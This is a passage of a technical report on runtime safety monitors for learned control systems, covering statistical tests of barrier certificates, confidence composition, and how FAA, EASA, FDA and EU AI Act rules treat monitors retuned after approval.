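Their barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

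1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
3. From any state in the safe region, the average value of B one step later is no higher than its present value.

If all three conditions hold, the probability that the system ever leaves the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. Suppose B starts at 0.05. If B reached 1 in more than 5 per cent of runs, its average over all runs would exceed 0.05, which would violate the third condition.

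In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the state is a single number x, the safe region lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is

r × x × (1 − x²)

where r is a random number between −1 and 2. They choose B = x². The average of r² is 1, so the average next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From x = 0.4, B falls from 0.16 to 0.113 on average, and the certificate guarantees at least an 84 per cent chance of staying safe. The true chance is 100 per cent, because x can never get beyond 0.77. A valid certificate can thus overstate the danger considerably.

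Developers usually can't write such a function by hand for a robot, so they train a network to produce it. They can build the first two conditions into the network's output. The third depends on how the robot moves, so it may fail in states missing from the training data or after a motor wears out.

### Evidence that an operator can check at any time

The monitor tests the third condition by keeping a running measure of evidence, M, which starts at 1:

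M(new) = M(old) × (1 + λ × change in B)

This works like a gambler's account. Before each step, the gambler bets that B will rise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If B is 0.10 and λ is 5, a rise to 0.14 multiplies the account by 1.2, and a fall to 0.06 multiplies it by 0.8. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so no betting strategy can make the account grow on average. A large balance is therefore evidence against the certificate.

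The rule for λ uses only past changes in B. The bet is larger when B has been rising steadily, and zero when the recent changes add up to a fall. Older changes lose about half their weight every eight steps. Without this discount, an earlier fall in B could hide a recent rise. The rule also caps λ at 1/B so the account can never go below zero.

With α = 0.05, the simplest alarm threshold is 1/α = 20. If the certificate is valid and the gambler stops as soon as the account reaches 20, the final balance still averages at most 1 across all runs, so the account can reach 20 in at most one run in 20. This limit covers the whole run, so the operator can check the evidence after every step and stop at any time. An ordinary statistical test does not allow this. With 100 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99 per cent.

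Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change during a run of known length, which they call an episode:

threshold at step t = a^(K − t) / α

K is the number of steps in the episode, and a expresses how patient the monitor should be. These are three settings they tested with α = 0.05 and K = 400:

| Setting | Threshold at the start | Halfway | At the end | Limit on false alarms per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
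| Impatient | 7.4 | 12.1 | 20 | 13.6% |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Patient | 1,092 | 148 | 20 | 5% |

Engineers fix this schedule before the episode, whereas adaptive conformal inference adjusts the level in response to the data. A monitor that waits longer before raising an alarm ignores brief disturbances after start-up but detects real problems later. A shorter wait allows a faster response but weakens the limit on false alarms.

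### The error level limits false alarms, not missed hazards

In this method, a false alarm is an alarm about a valid certificate. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the 5 per cent limit, so meeting the limit does not show how often a monitor will detect an invalid certificate, let alone an approaching accident.

The limit on λ can cause the monitor to miss a hazard. While B climbs steadily, the evidence can grow at most in proportion to B. If B starts at 0.1 and climbs to 1 as the system leaves the safe region, the evidence reaches at most 10, and a threshold of 20 produces no alarm. The lack of an alarm is statistically correct, because a valid certificate with a starting value of 0.1 allows up to one run in ten to leave. A single exit is therefore too little evidence for an alarm, even though it may be an accident.

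In tests with valid certificates, Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, and the monitor stayed within its false-alarm limits. With the constant threshold, the worst starting state produced false alarms in 0.9 per cent of runs. They then tested invalid certificates, stopping the system when the alarm came. In the table, the first two systems used the patient setting, and the robot arm used the impatient one.

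| System | Runs with an alarm | Left the safe region without the stop | Left it with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with an added disturbance | 47.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with a learned controller | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76.1% | 46.1% | 10.6% |

The monitor raised an alarm in nearly half of the disturbed oscillator's runs, although the oscillator never left its safe region. The alarms correctly indicated that the disturbance had invalidated the certificate, but they were unnecessary for an operator who cares only about safety.

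The robot arm, also simulated, is the most realistic of the three systems. A large network converted camera images and a written instruction into movements, and the arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Its safety property was to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. The researchers added faults such as commands rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, or a constant sideways force on the hand. The arm left the box in 83 of the 180 faulty runs. When the monitor's alarm locked the brakes, the arm left the box in only 19 runs, so the monitor's coverage was 77 per cent. The arm left the box in 40 runs with the constant threshold and 65 with the patient one.

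Many of the remaining exits took only 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, which was too short for the evidence to build up. The stop also interrupted runs that would have stayed inside the box. With the weaker of the two forces, the arm never left the box, but the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 30 runs. The stop reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, from 12 of 180 to 10, because the faults had already ruined most of the tasks.

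None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm. That is reassuring but limited evidence, because α was 0.1 for the arm and the impatient setting raised the limit on false alarms to about 27 per cent. The limit also assumes that the certificate was valid, but the researchers trained each certificate on 20 normal runs and did not prove it valid. B's inputs were 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including the objects' positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

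### Updates only between episodes

The controller and the certificate B both stay frozen during an episode. If training changed B between two steps, a rise in its value could come from the new function instead of the arm's movement, so the rise would not count as evidence.

Between episodes, developers can use the recorded runs to repair the system. For the arm, the researchers estimated how each fault distorted the commands and corrected for it. Runs that left the box fell from 83 to 1, and completed tasks rose from 12 to 101. Early alarms made some repairs harder because they left less data. When the commands to the bowl task were rotated by 137 or 180 degrees, the corrected arm succeeded in 1 of 20 runs after impatient monitoring, compared with 16 after monitoring with the constant threshold.

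For the oscillator with the learned controller, they retrained the controller and the certificate together. Only 0.04 per cent of runs then left the safe region, and the monitor raised no alarms. The lack of alarms does not prove that the new certificate is valid, because the monitor can miss an invalid one.

The evidence resets to 1 at the start of every episode, so a small defect that never produces enough evidence in a single episode may go undetected for years. The allowance for false alarms also resets, so the chance of at least one false alarm can grow with every episode. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the allowance among episodes. To keep the total chance at 5 per cent over 1,000 episodes, each episode would need a threshold of 20,000 instead of 20, and the monitor would detect real problems later or not at all.

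### Combining confidence in a proof's assumptions

The proof for the rover's switch held only while the brakes, sensors and timing matched its assumptions. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to monitor such assumptions directly. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds, and they combine these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

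If two assumptions must both hold and their monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine the values is to multiply them, which gives 0.72. A weighted average can hide a failure. If one monitor reports 0.99 and the other 0.05, an equally weighted average is 0.52, whereas the product is about 0.05.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent. Suppose fog breaks two assumptions at once in one run out of ten, and nothing else breaks either. Both hold 90 per cent of the time, but the product gives 81 per cent, which errs on the cautious side. If the assumptions are instead that each of two redundant sensors works, and the proof needs only one of them, assuming independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 per cent, which is too high because the true figure is still 90 per cent.

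Each monitor also has to be calibrated, which means that an assumption should hold in about 80 per cent of the cases in which its monitor reports 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust the monitors on recorded data and calculate how the remaining errors combine. If a product reports confidence x, and the two monitors are off by at most e₁ and e₂, the chance that both assumptions hold is at least

(x − e₁) × (x − e₂)

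provided that neither bracket is negative and that certain independence conditions hold. With x = 0.9 and errors of 0.05, this is 0.85² = 0.72. A reported confidence of 90 per cent therefore guarantees only 72 per cent.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that must gather speed to climb a hill, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay 10 to 50 m from a pipeline. They measured how well each monitor separated moments that led to safe outcomes from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

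| System | Monitor of starting or current state | Monitor of the model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The combination helped in both cases, but only slightly for the underwater vehicle. For each system, the product's confidence was about 18 percentage points too high in one range of reported values. When the team recalibrated the monitors to be more cautious, this overconfidence disappeared for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed for the car. One of the car's monitors had become more cautious on average but less cautious in its most confident reports, which matter most for safety. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a confidence as an early warning, not as the final judgment of safety.

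The calibration comes from recorded data and stays fixed in operation, so a shift in the data can invalidate it, as it can an ordinary conformal margin. The monitors also cover only assumptions that someone wrote down.

### What a certifier would still have to ask

The guarantees differ most in the period they cover.

| Method | Guarantee | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The next error is within the margin with a stated probability | Each prediction, while new cases resemble the old ones |
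| Adaptive conformal inference | The average miss rate approaches the target | The long run, for any data |
| Testing a barrier certificate | A valid certificate causes an alarm with at most a stated probability | One episode, with everything frozen |
| Confidence composition | The reported confidence is within a calculated error of the true chance of safety | The present moment, in conditions like those used for calibration |

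None of these is a rate of accidents per hour, the measure that aviation rules require. If the cart makes one prediction a second, a long-run miss rate of 5 per cent allows 180 misses an hour. A certifier would have to ask how many consecutive misses the cart can survive, and what it does when the circle becomes infinitely large. A cart could stop, but stopping would not protect a drone in the path of a frisbee.

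The episode length used in the certificate test needs to be justified. If 50 carts each work 250 shifts a year and every shift is an episode, a 5 per cent limit allows 625 false alarms a year on average. The certifier would also need measured coverage for the carts' likely faults, including those that cause an accident within two seconds. Developers may replace the controller and the certificate after any shift, so someone has to decide which of those measurements still apply after a replacement.

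## Approval rules for systems that change after approval

A certifier who accepts a monitor's measured coverage must also decide which changes would make that measurement outdated. Aviation regulators, medical regulators and the European Union have each addressed this question. They differ most over changes the developer planned before approval.

Suppose a monitor scores each camera image by its distance from the training data and rejects any image that scores above 3.0. The manufacturer has installed it in 200 machines. Each week it collects the scores from the whole fleet and resets the threshold so that the monitor rejects about 3 per cent of images. Before approval, engineers tested three settings, with these invented results:

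| Threshold | Misread images let through | Correctly read images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20% | 6% |
| 3.0 | 26% | 2% |
| 3.4 | 32% | 1% |

Raising the threshold never makes the monitor reject an image it had accepted, so testing the two ends of a range gives the highest error rates for any setting within it. On these test images, any setting from 2.5 to 3.4 lets through at most 32 per cent of misread images and rejects at most 6 per cent of correctly read ones. A weekly change within this range therefore looks easy to approve.

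Weekly retuning can hide a change in the fleet's images. Suppose dust on the lenses adds 0.5 to every score. With a fixed threshold, the monitor would reject more images, and somebody would notice. Retuning raises the threshold to 3.5, which brings the rejection rate back to 3 per cent, so the monitor no longer responds to the dust. An approval rule should allow routine changes but block this one.

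### The FAA's two kinds of AI

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is static in operation, from learning AI, and this distinction determines how it would treat the weekly change. It expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI. A developer may record data in service, retrain the system and release an update, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often developers can update, and wants future assurance methods to include proportionate ways of checking a revision.

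Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI system, because it may have changed again by the next flight, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests that this may need new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or "recurrent certification". It gives such systems a lower priority, and in July 2024 it expected them to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed assurance methods might be possible in three to five years for safety-critical learned AI, which does not keep learning in operation.

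The FAA's definitions of learned and learning AI do not clearly cover every way of updating the threshold weekly. The agency describes learned AI as under the designer's direct control and learning AI as adapting in the operational environment. If engineers calculate a new threshold, test it and release it, the monitor is learned AI with 52 versions a year. If each aircraft adjusts its own threshold in flight, the monitor is learning AI. But a program on the ground could calculate the threshold every Sunday and send it to the fleet without anyone reviewing it. The monitor would then be static during every flight, although no designer would directly control its changes.

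Assuring the safety of each new version does not have to mean a new FAA approval each time. US aviation rules provide a simpler approval route for minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, than for major ones. A new threshold alters when a safety monitor intervenes, so it could easily count as major. The software standard DO-178C can reduce the work by allowing for parameter data items, which are values stored separately from the program. If developers verify the program for the whole permitted range of values, they can later change a value and verify it without verifying the program again. This would suit a threshold that can vary between 2.5 and 3.4.

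The FAA's plans include two very different kinds of monitoring. For in-service monitoring, a company collects performance data across its fleet and looks for deterioration. This is part of the existing programme for keeping approved aircraft safe, which would also deal with operating conditions that drift outside those considered at approval. A runtime monitor acts within seconds on one aircraft, and the FAA treats this use as a research topic.

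The FAA wants that research to answer three questions. Was the monitor's model designed correctly? How confident can anyone be in the backup? And if the backup can guarantee safety, why is it not the primary system? The rover example suggests an answer to the last question, since its backup controller could avoid obstacles but could not seek the target. An aircraft developer would have to show that the backup is safe enough to trust and explain what it cannot do.

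The FAA's roadmap is a plan that the agency intends to revise, not binding law. In the meantime, the FAA negotiates requirements with each applicant through project-specific "issue papers". An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can incorporate AI.

Research on evidence has also focused mostly on static models. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), written at NASA to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues focus on neural networks that finish training before use. They describe how developers could replace one static model with another, retrained on service data after a set period or number of operations. They do not try to settle how much evidence a given level of risk requires.

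### EASA's guidance and its proposal of 2025

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about online learning. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of draft specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that the proposal does not currently permit online learning during operations in certified environments. Systems must learn offline, and developers must introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Organisations must also define performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep traceable records.

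The engineers' weekly release is therefore allowed in principle, but a threshold that adjusts itself in flight is not. It is again unclear whether the unattended ground program would be allowed. It learns offline, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that a process is controlled if nobody reviews the result. EASA also doesn't explain who would approve each of the 52 updates. Under existing European rules, an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, so the answer depends largely on whether EASA classifies a new threshold as a minor change.

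In September 2026, EASA (2026) still described this as a proposal in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A second proposal would connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Until these proposals take effect, applicants have EASA's concept papers, which are guidance. Issue 02 dates from March 2024. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

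Issue 02 limits even AI that does not change after approval. EASA initially accepts supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, only in components below the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It accepts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D, the level for minor failures. A monitor that measures distance from unlabelled training images would probably count as unsupervised. If so, it could not serve as an aircraft's main protection against a catastrophic failure, even if its threshold never changed.

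A well-assured monitor normally allows the function it watches to have a lower assurance level. EASA does not currently allow any reduction for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", which is the learned model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A monitor built into the constituent therefore does not lower the assurance level required for the network. EASA's wording does not mention a monitor in a separate conventional subsystem.

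One of the four building blocks in EASA's framework, safety risk mitigation, covers protective measures for the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain or verify a learned model. Runtime monitors fit naturally there. EASA also asks for data recording, both to monitor safety continuously and to help accident investigators. This recording is in-service monitoring in the FAA's sense.

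How much a monitor may do by itself depends on which of EASA's three levels of AI it falls under. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely, if at all. A learned monitor that warns the pilot would be Level 1, and one that takes control but lets the pilot override it would be Level 2. A monitor that has to act when nobody can override it would be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

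The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace their decision-making, and that human operators must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, the second demand would also rule out a learned monitor that overrides a pilot the way the F-16's ground collision system does.

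### The joint industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are developing a common standard for AI, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The FAA lists it as a standard for learned AI, so it does not cover systems that keep learning during operation. The engineers' weekly releases would be a series of frozen versions. A conventional monitor would still have to meet the existing standards for systems and software.

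An industry standard has regulatory force only when a regulator accepts it as a way to comply with the rules. In 2024 the FAA gave no date for accepting this one, and EASA does not mention it in its September 2026 paper. An applicant who wants to retune a monitor can't yet rely on the standard to determine how much evidence each new version needs.

### A change approved before it happens

Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the plan into three parts.

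The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and install it, and gives the criteria an update must meet. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes could affect each other.

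An early example of a product with a plan for future modifications is Caption Guidance, software that shows a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress had written such plans into law, and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of one. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses without expertise in ultrasound used the software, and cardiologists judged the quality of their images. A protocol for an update could require a similar study or justify a smaller test for a smaller change.

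Suppose an ultrasound device of this kind contained the monitor with the weekly threshold. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it could contain for the weekly threshold |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | One value, between 2.5 and 3.4, changed at most once a week on all devices |
| Modification protocol | Calculate the value from fleet scores; test it on a fixed set of labelled images; install it only if at most 32% of misread images get through; restore the old value if complaints rise |
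| Impact assessment | A higher value interrupts fewer scans but accepts more bad images; retraining the image network would make the old test results unreliable |

The protocol should compare every update with the originally authorised version, not the previous one, because small changes could otherwise add up, as they did for the cart's threshold. The test images also have to represent current use. A fixed set of clean images would not reveal that the fleet's lenses had become dusty, so the protocol should include recent images that experts have labelled.

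The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual changes. The FDA asks the manufacturer to specify which it intends, and whether a change will apply to all devices or only to some, such as those in one hospital. In principle, the FDA could therefore authorise the unattended program, whose status under the aviation rules is unclear. The manufacturer would have to convince the FDA that the automatic tests were good enough to replace an engineer's review.

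The law requires that the device remain safe and effective without the planned change. This allows retuning that improves a monitor that already works, but it is hard to reconcile with a monitor that becomes unsafe unless it is retuned every week. A manufacturer who argues that the threshold must follow changing conditions would have to show that the device is still safe if the updates stop.

If dust raised the threshold to 3.5, the change would fall outside the plan and the ordinary rules would apply. Those rules require a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Widening the range in the plan would generally need a new submission too. If the dust raised the threshold only to 3.3, the change would be within the plan and would go through unless the test images exposed the problem.

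### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in road traffic management. Suppose the monitor checks images for a network that keeps traffic lights red while a pedestrian is still crossing. When the monitor rejects an image, the lights use a longer fixed cycle.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on the market and another after any substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider must also document how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements as it changes.

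It is unclear whether the monitor "continues to learn" if it stays frozen all week and receives a new threshold on Sunday. The answer may not matter much, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment. Both the engineers' release and the automatic one could therefore avoid a new assessment.

An unplanned threshold of 3.5 would not automatically require a new approval either. Besides being unplanned, the change must affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical limit, so somebody has to judge whether a monitor that lets more misread images through is still accurate and robust enough. For road traffic systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a "new approval" would mean that the provider repeats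 its own assessment, without an outside body deciding whether the monitor is still safe.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This duty bears directly on retuning, because if the monitor's own rejections determine next week's threshold, its output influences its future behaviour. It is less clear whether a threshold that rises with the dust involves "biased" output, but a cautious developer would treat it as the kind of feedback loop the Article is meant to control. The Article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but does not require a runtime monitor.

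These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments have moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Aviation is mostly outside this arrangement. Article 108 of the Act amends aviation law to require the EU to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that section. Section 2 includes Article 15, on robustness and feedback loops, but the exemption for planned learning is in Article 43, which belongs to Section 5. The same weekly change could therefore be exempt from a new assessment at a road junction but not on an aircraft.

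### When the weekly change needs a new approval

The table shows the three approaches applied to the same monitor in an aircraft, an ultrasound device and a road junction. Any advance plan is assumed to cover thresholds from 2.5 to 3.4.

| Change | Aviation: FAA and EASA's proposal | Medicine: FDA | Road traffic: EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers test and release 3.1 | New assurance evidence each time; **open:** whether the regulator must approve each change | No new submission if the plan covers it | No new assessment if planned |
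| A ground program installs 3.1 without review | **Open:** neither regulator's definitions settle this case | No new submission if the plan covers automatic changes | No new assessment if planned |
| The monitor changes its own threshold in operation | FAA has no established method; EASA would not permit it | Possible if the plan covers it | No new assessment if planned |
| The new value is 3.5 | New evidence, and probably a new approval | Probably a new submission | **Open:** depends on whether the change affects compliance |

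A plan that covers the whole range can greatly reduce testing, because the manufacturer runs the main tests once and adds a smaller check each week. But the reduction depends on the test results staying valid for a year, and the manufacturer is retuning the monitor because it expects conditions to change.

### Moving part of certification to run time

John Rushby argued in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) that if a system takes its final form during operation, some of its certification has to happen then too. He developed the idea in *Runtime Certification* (2008). Assessors would approve an assurance case in advance, and software would complete parts of it when the missing information became available. A runtime monitor could supply some of that information by checking assumptions that engineers could not confirm beforehand.

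For the factory cart, assessors might approve the general argument that the cart can stop in time if its threshold is at least

5 + 0.5v + v² / (2b) + v

Here v is the cart's top speed, b is its braking rate, 5 m is the required clearance, 0.5v is the distance it covers before the brakes respond, and the final v allows for one second between readings. Suppose the cart measures its brakes on a wet floor and finds that b is 1.5 metres per second squared. With v at 2.5 metres per second, the threshold must be at least

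5 + 1.25 + 2.08 + 2.5 = 10.83 m

If a learning program then proposes 10.5 m, the certifying software rejects it, but 10.9 m passes and takes effect immediately. No assessor has to examine the new value, because the approved argument already covers every value that passes the test.

Denney, Pai and Habli extended the idea to the whole life of a system in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Engineers identify the doubtful parts of the assurance case, monitor data about them, analyse how the results affect confidence in the case, and then respond, perhaps by changing the system or the argument. For example, if the cart's brakes weaken over several months, the claim about braking loses support before the cart has an accident, and the operator can reduce the cart's speed.

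Schneider and Trapp had described a more restricted version in *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (2013). Engineers certify a set of conditional guarantees in advance, and the system checks during operation which conditions hold. For example, the system might guarantee full speed if two sensors work and half speed if only one does. The selection software can stay simple because it only chooses among guarantees that people have already reviewed.

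These proposals overlap somewhat with regulators' plans. The FAA and NASA are exploring a framework in which developers would use structured arguments to show that a system has three "overarching properties": its intended behaviour is right, it implements that behaviour correctly, and it has no unacceptable side effects. The FAA considers the last property the hardest to show for AI. It is studying these arguments as an alternative way to assure software, but has not proposed letting software complete an approval in flight.

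### Who certifies the certifying software?

The main objection is that software that approves changes becomes safety-critical itself. If it wrongly accepts a threshold of 10.5 m, the cart can hit someone even though every other component works as specified. The software therefore needs at least as much assurance as the monitor it approves. Certifying it with a second program would only move the problem to that program, and certifying it by conventional means would again require a finished, fixed design.

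The regress can stop at a small, fixed checker, like the independent tool that would check monitors drafted by a foundation model. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking each step is much simpler. The cart's formula takes only a few lines of code, which engineers can verify once. A fixed checker works well when a short calculation or a formal proof can justify the change.

Checking a proof provides less assurance when the evidence is statistical. The checker can confirm that the formula gives 10.83 m, but it cannot verify that the braking test took place on the wettest part of the floor. For the camera monitor, it can confirm that a new threshold passed a test on 5,000 images, but not that those images resemble next week's. The evidence for the inputs needs to be assessed separately from the proof of the calculation, and the inputs are most likely to change.

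Some properties also have no rule that a checker could apply. Goodloe points out in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a monitor can check whether an aircraft stays inside a defined area, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. He recommends building learned systems first where engineers can write a precise specification. Run-time certification has the same limit, so it would suit the cart's stopping distance much better than the landing camera's reading of a runway.

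Goodloe also discusses licensing a learned system more like a human operator, by having it pass tests. The FAA's idea of recurrent certification is close to this, since pilots also pass regular checks. But Goodloe notes that human licensing relies on maturity and supervised experience as well as an exam, and nobody knows how to establish the equivalent for software. The interval between checks would matter too. If checks took place every six months and the threshold changed every week, about 26 versions would enter service between checks.

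Engineers would also have to decide what happens when the certifying software withdraws its approval during operation. The factory cart can stop and wait for a technician, but an aircraft in flight needs another controller or monitor that was approved beforehand and whose approval does not depend on the assumption that just failed.
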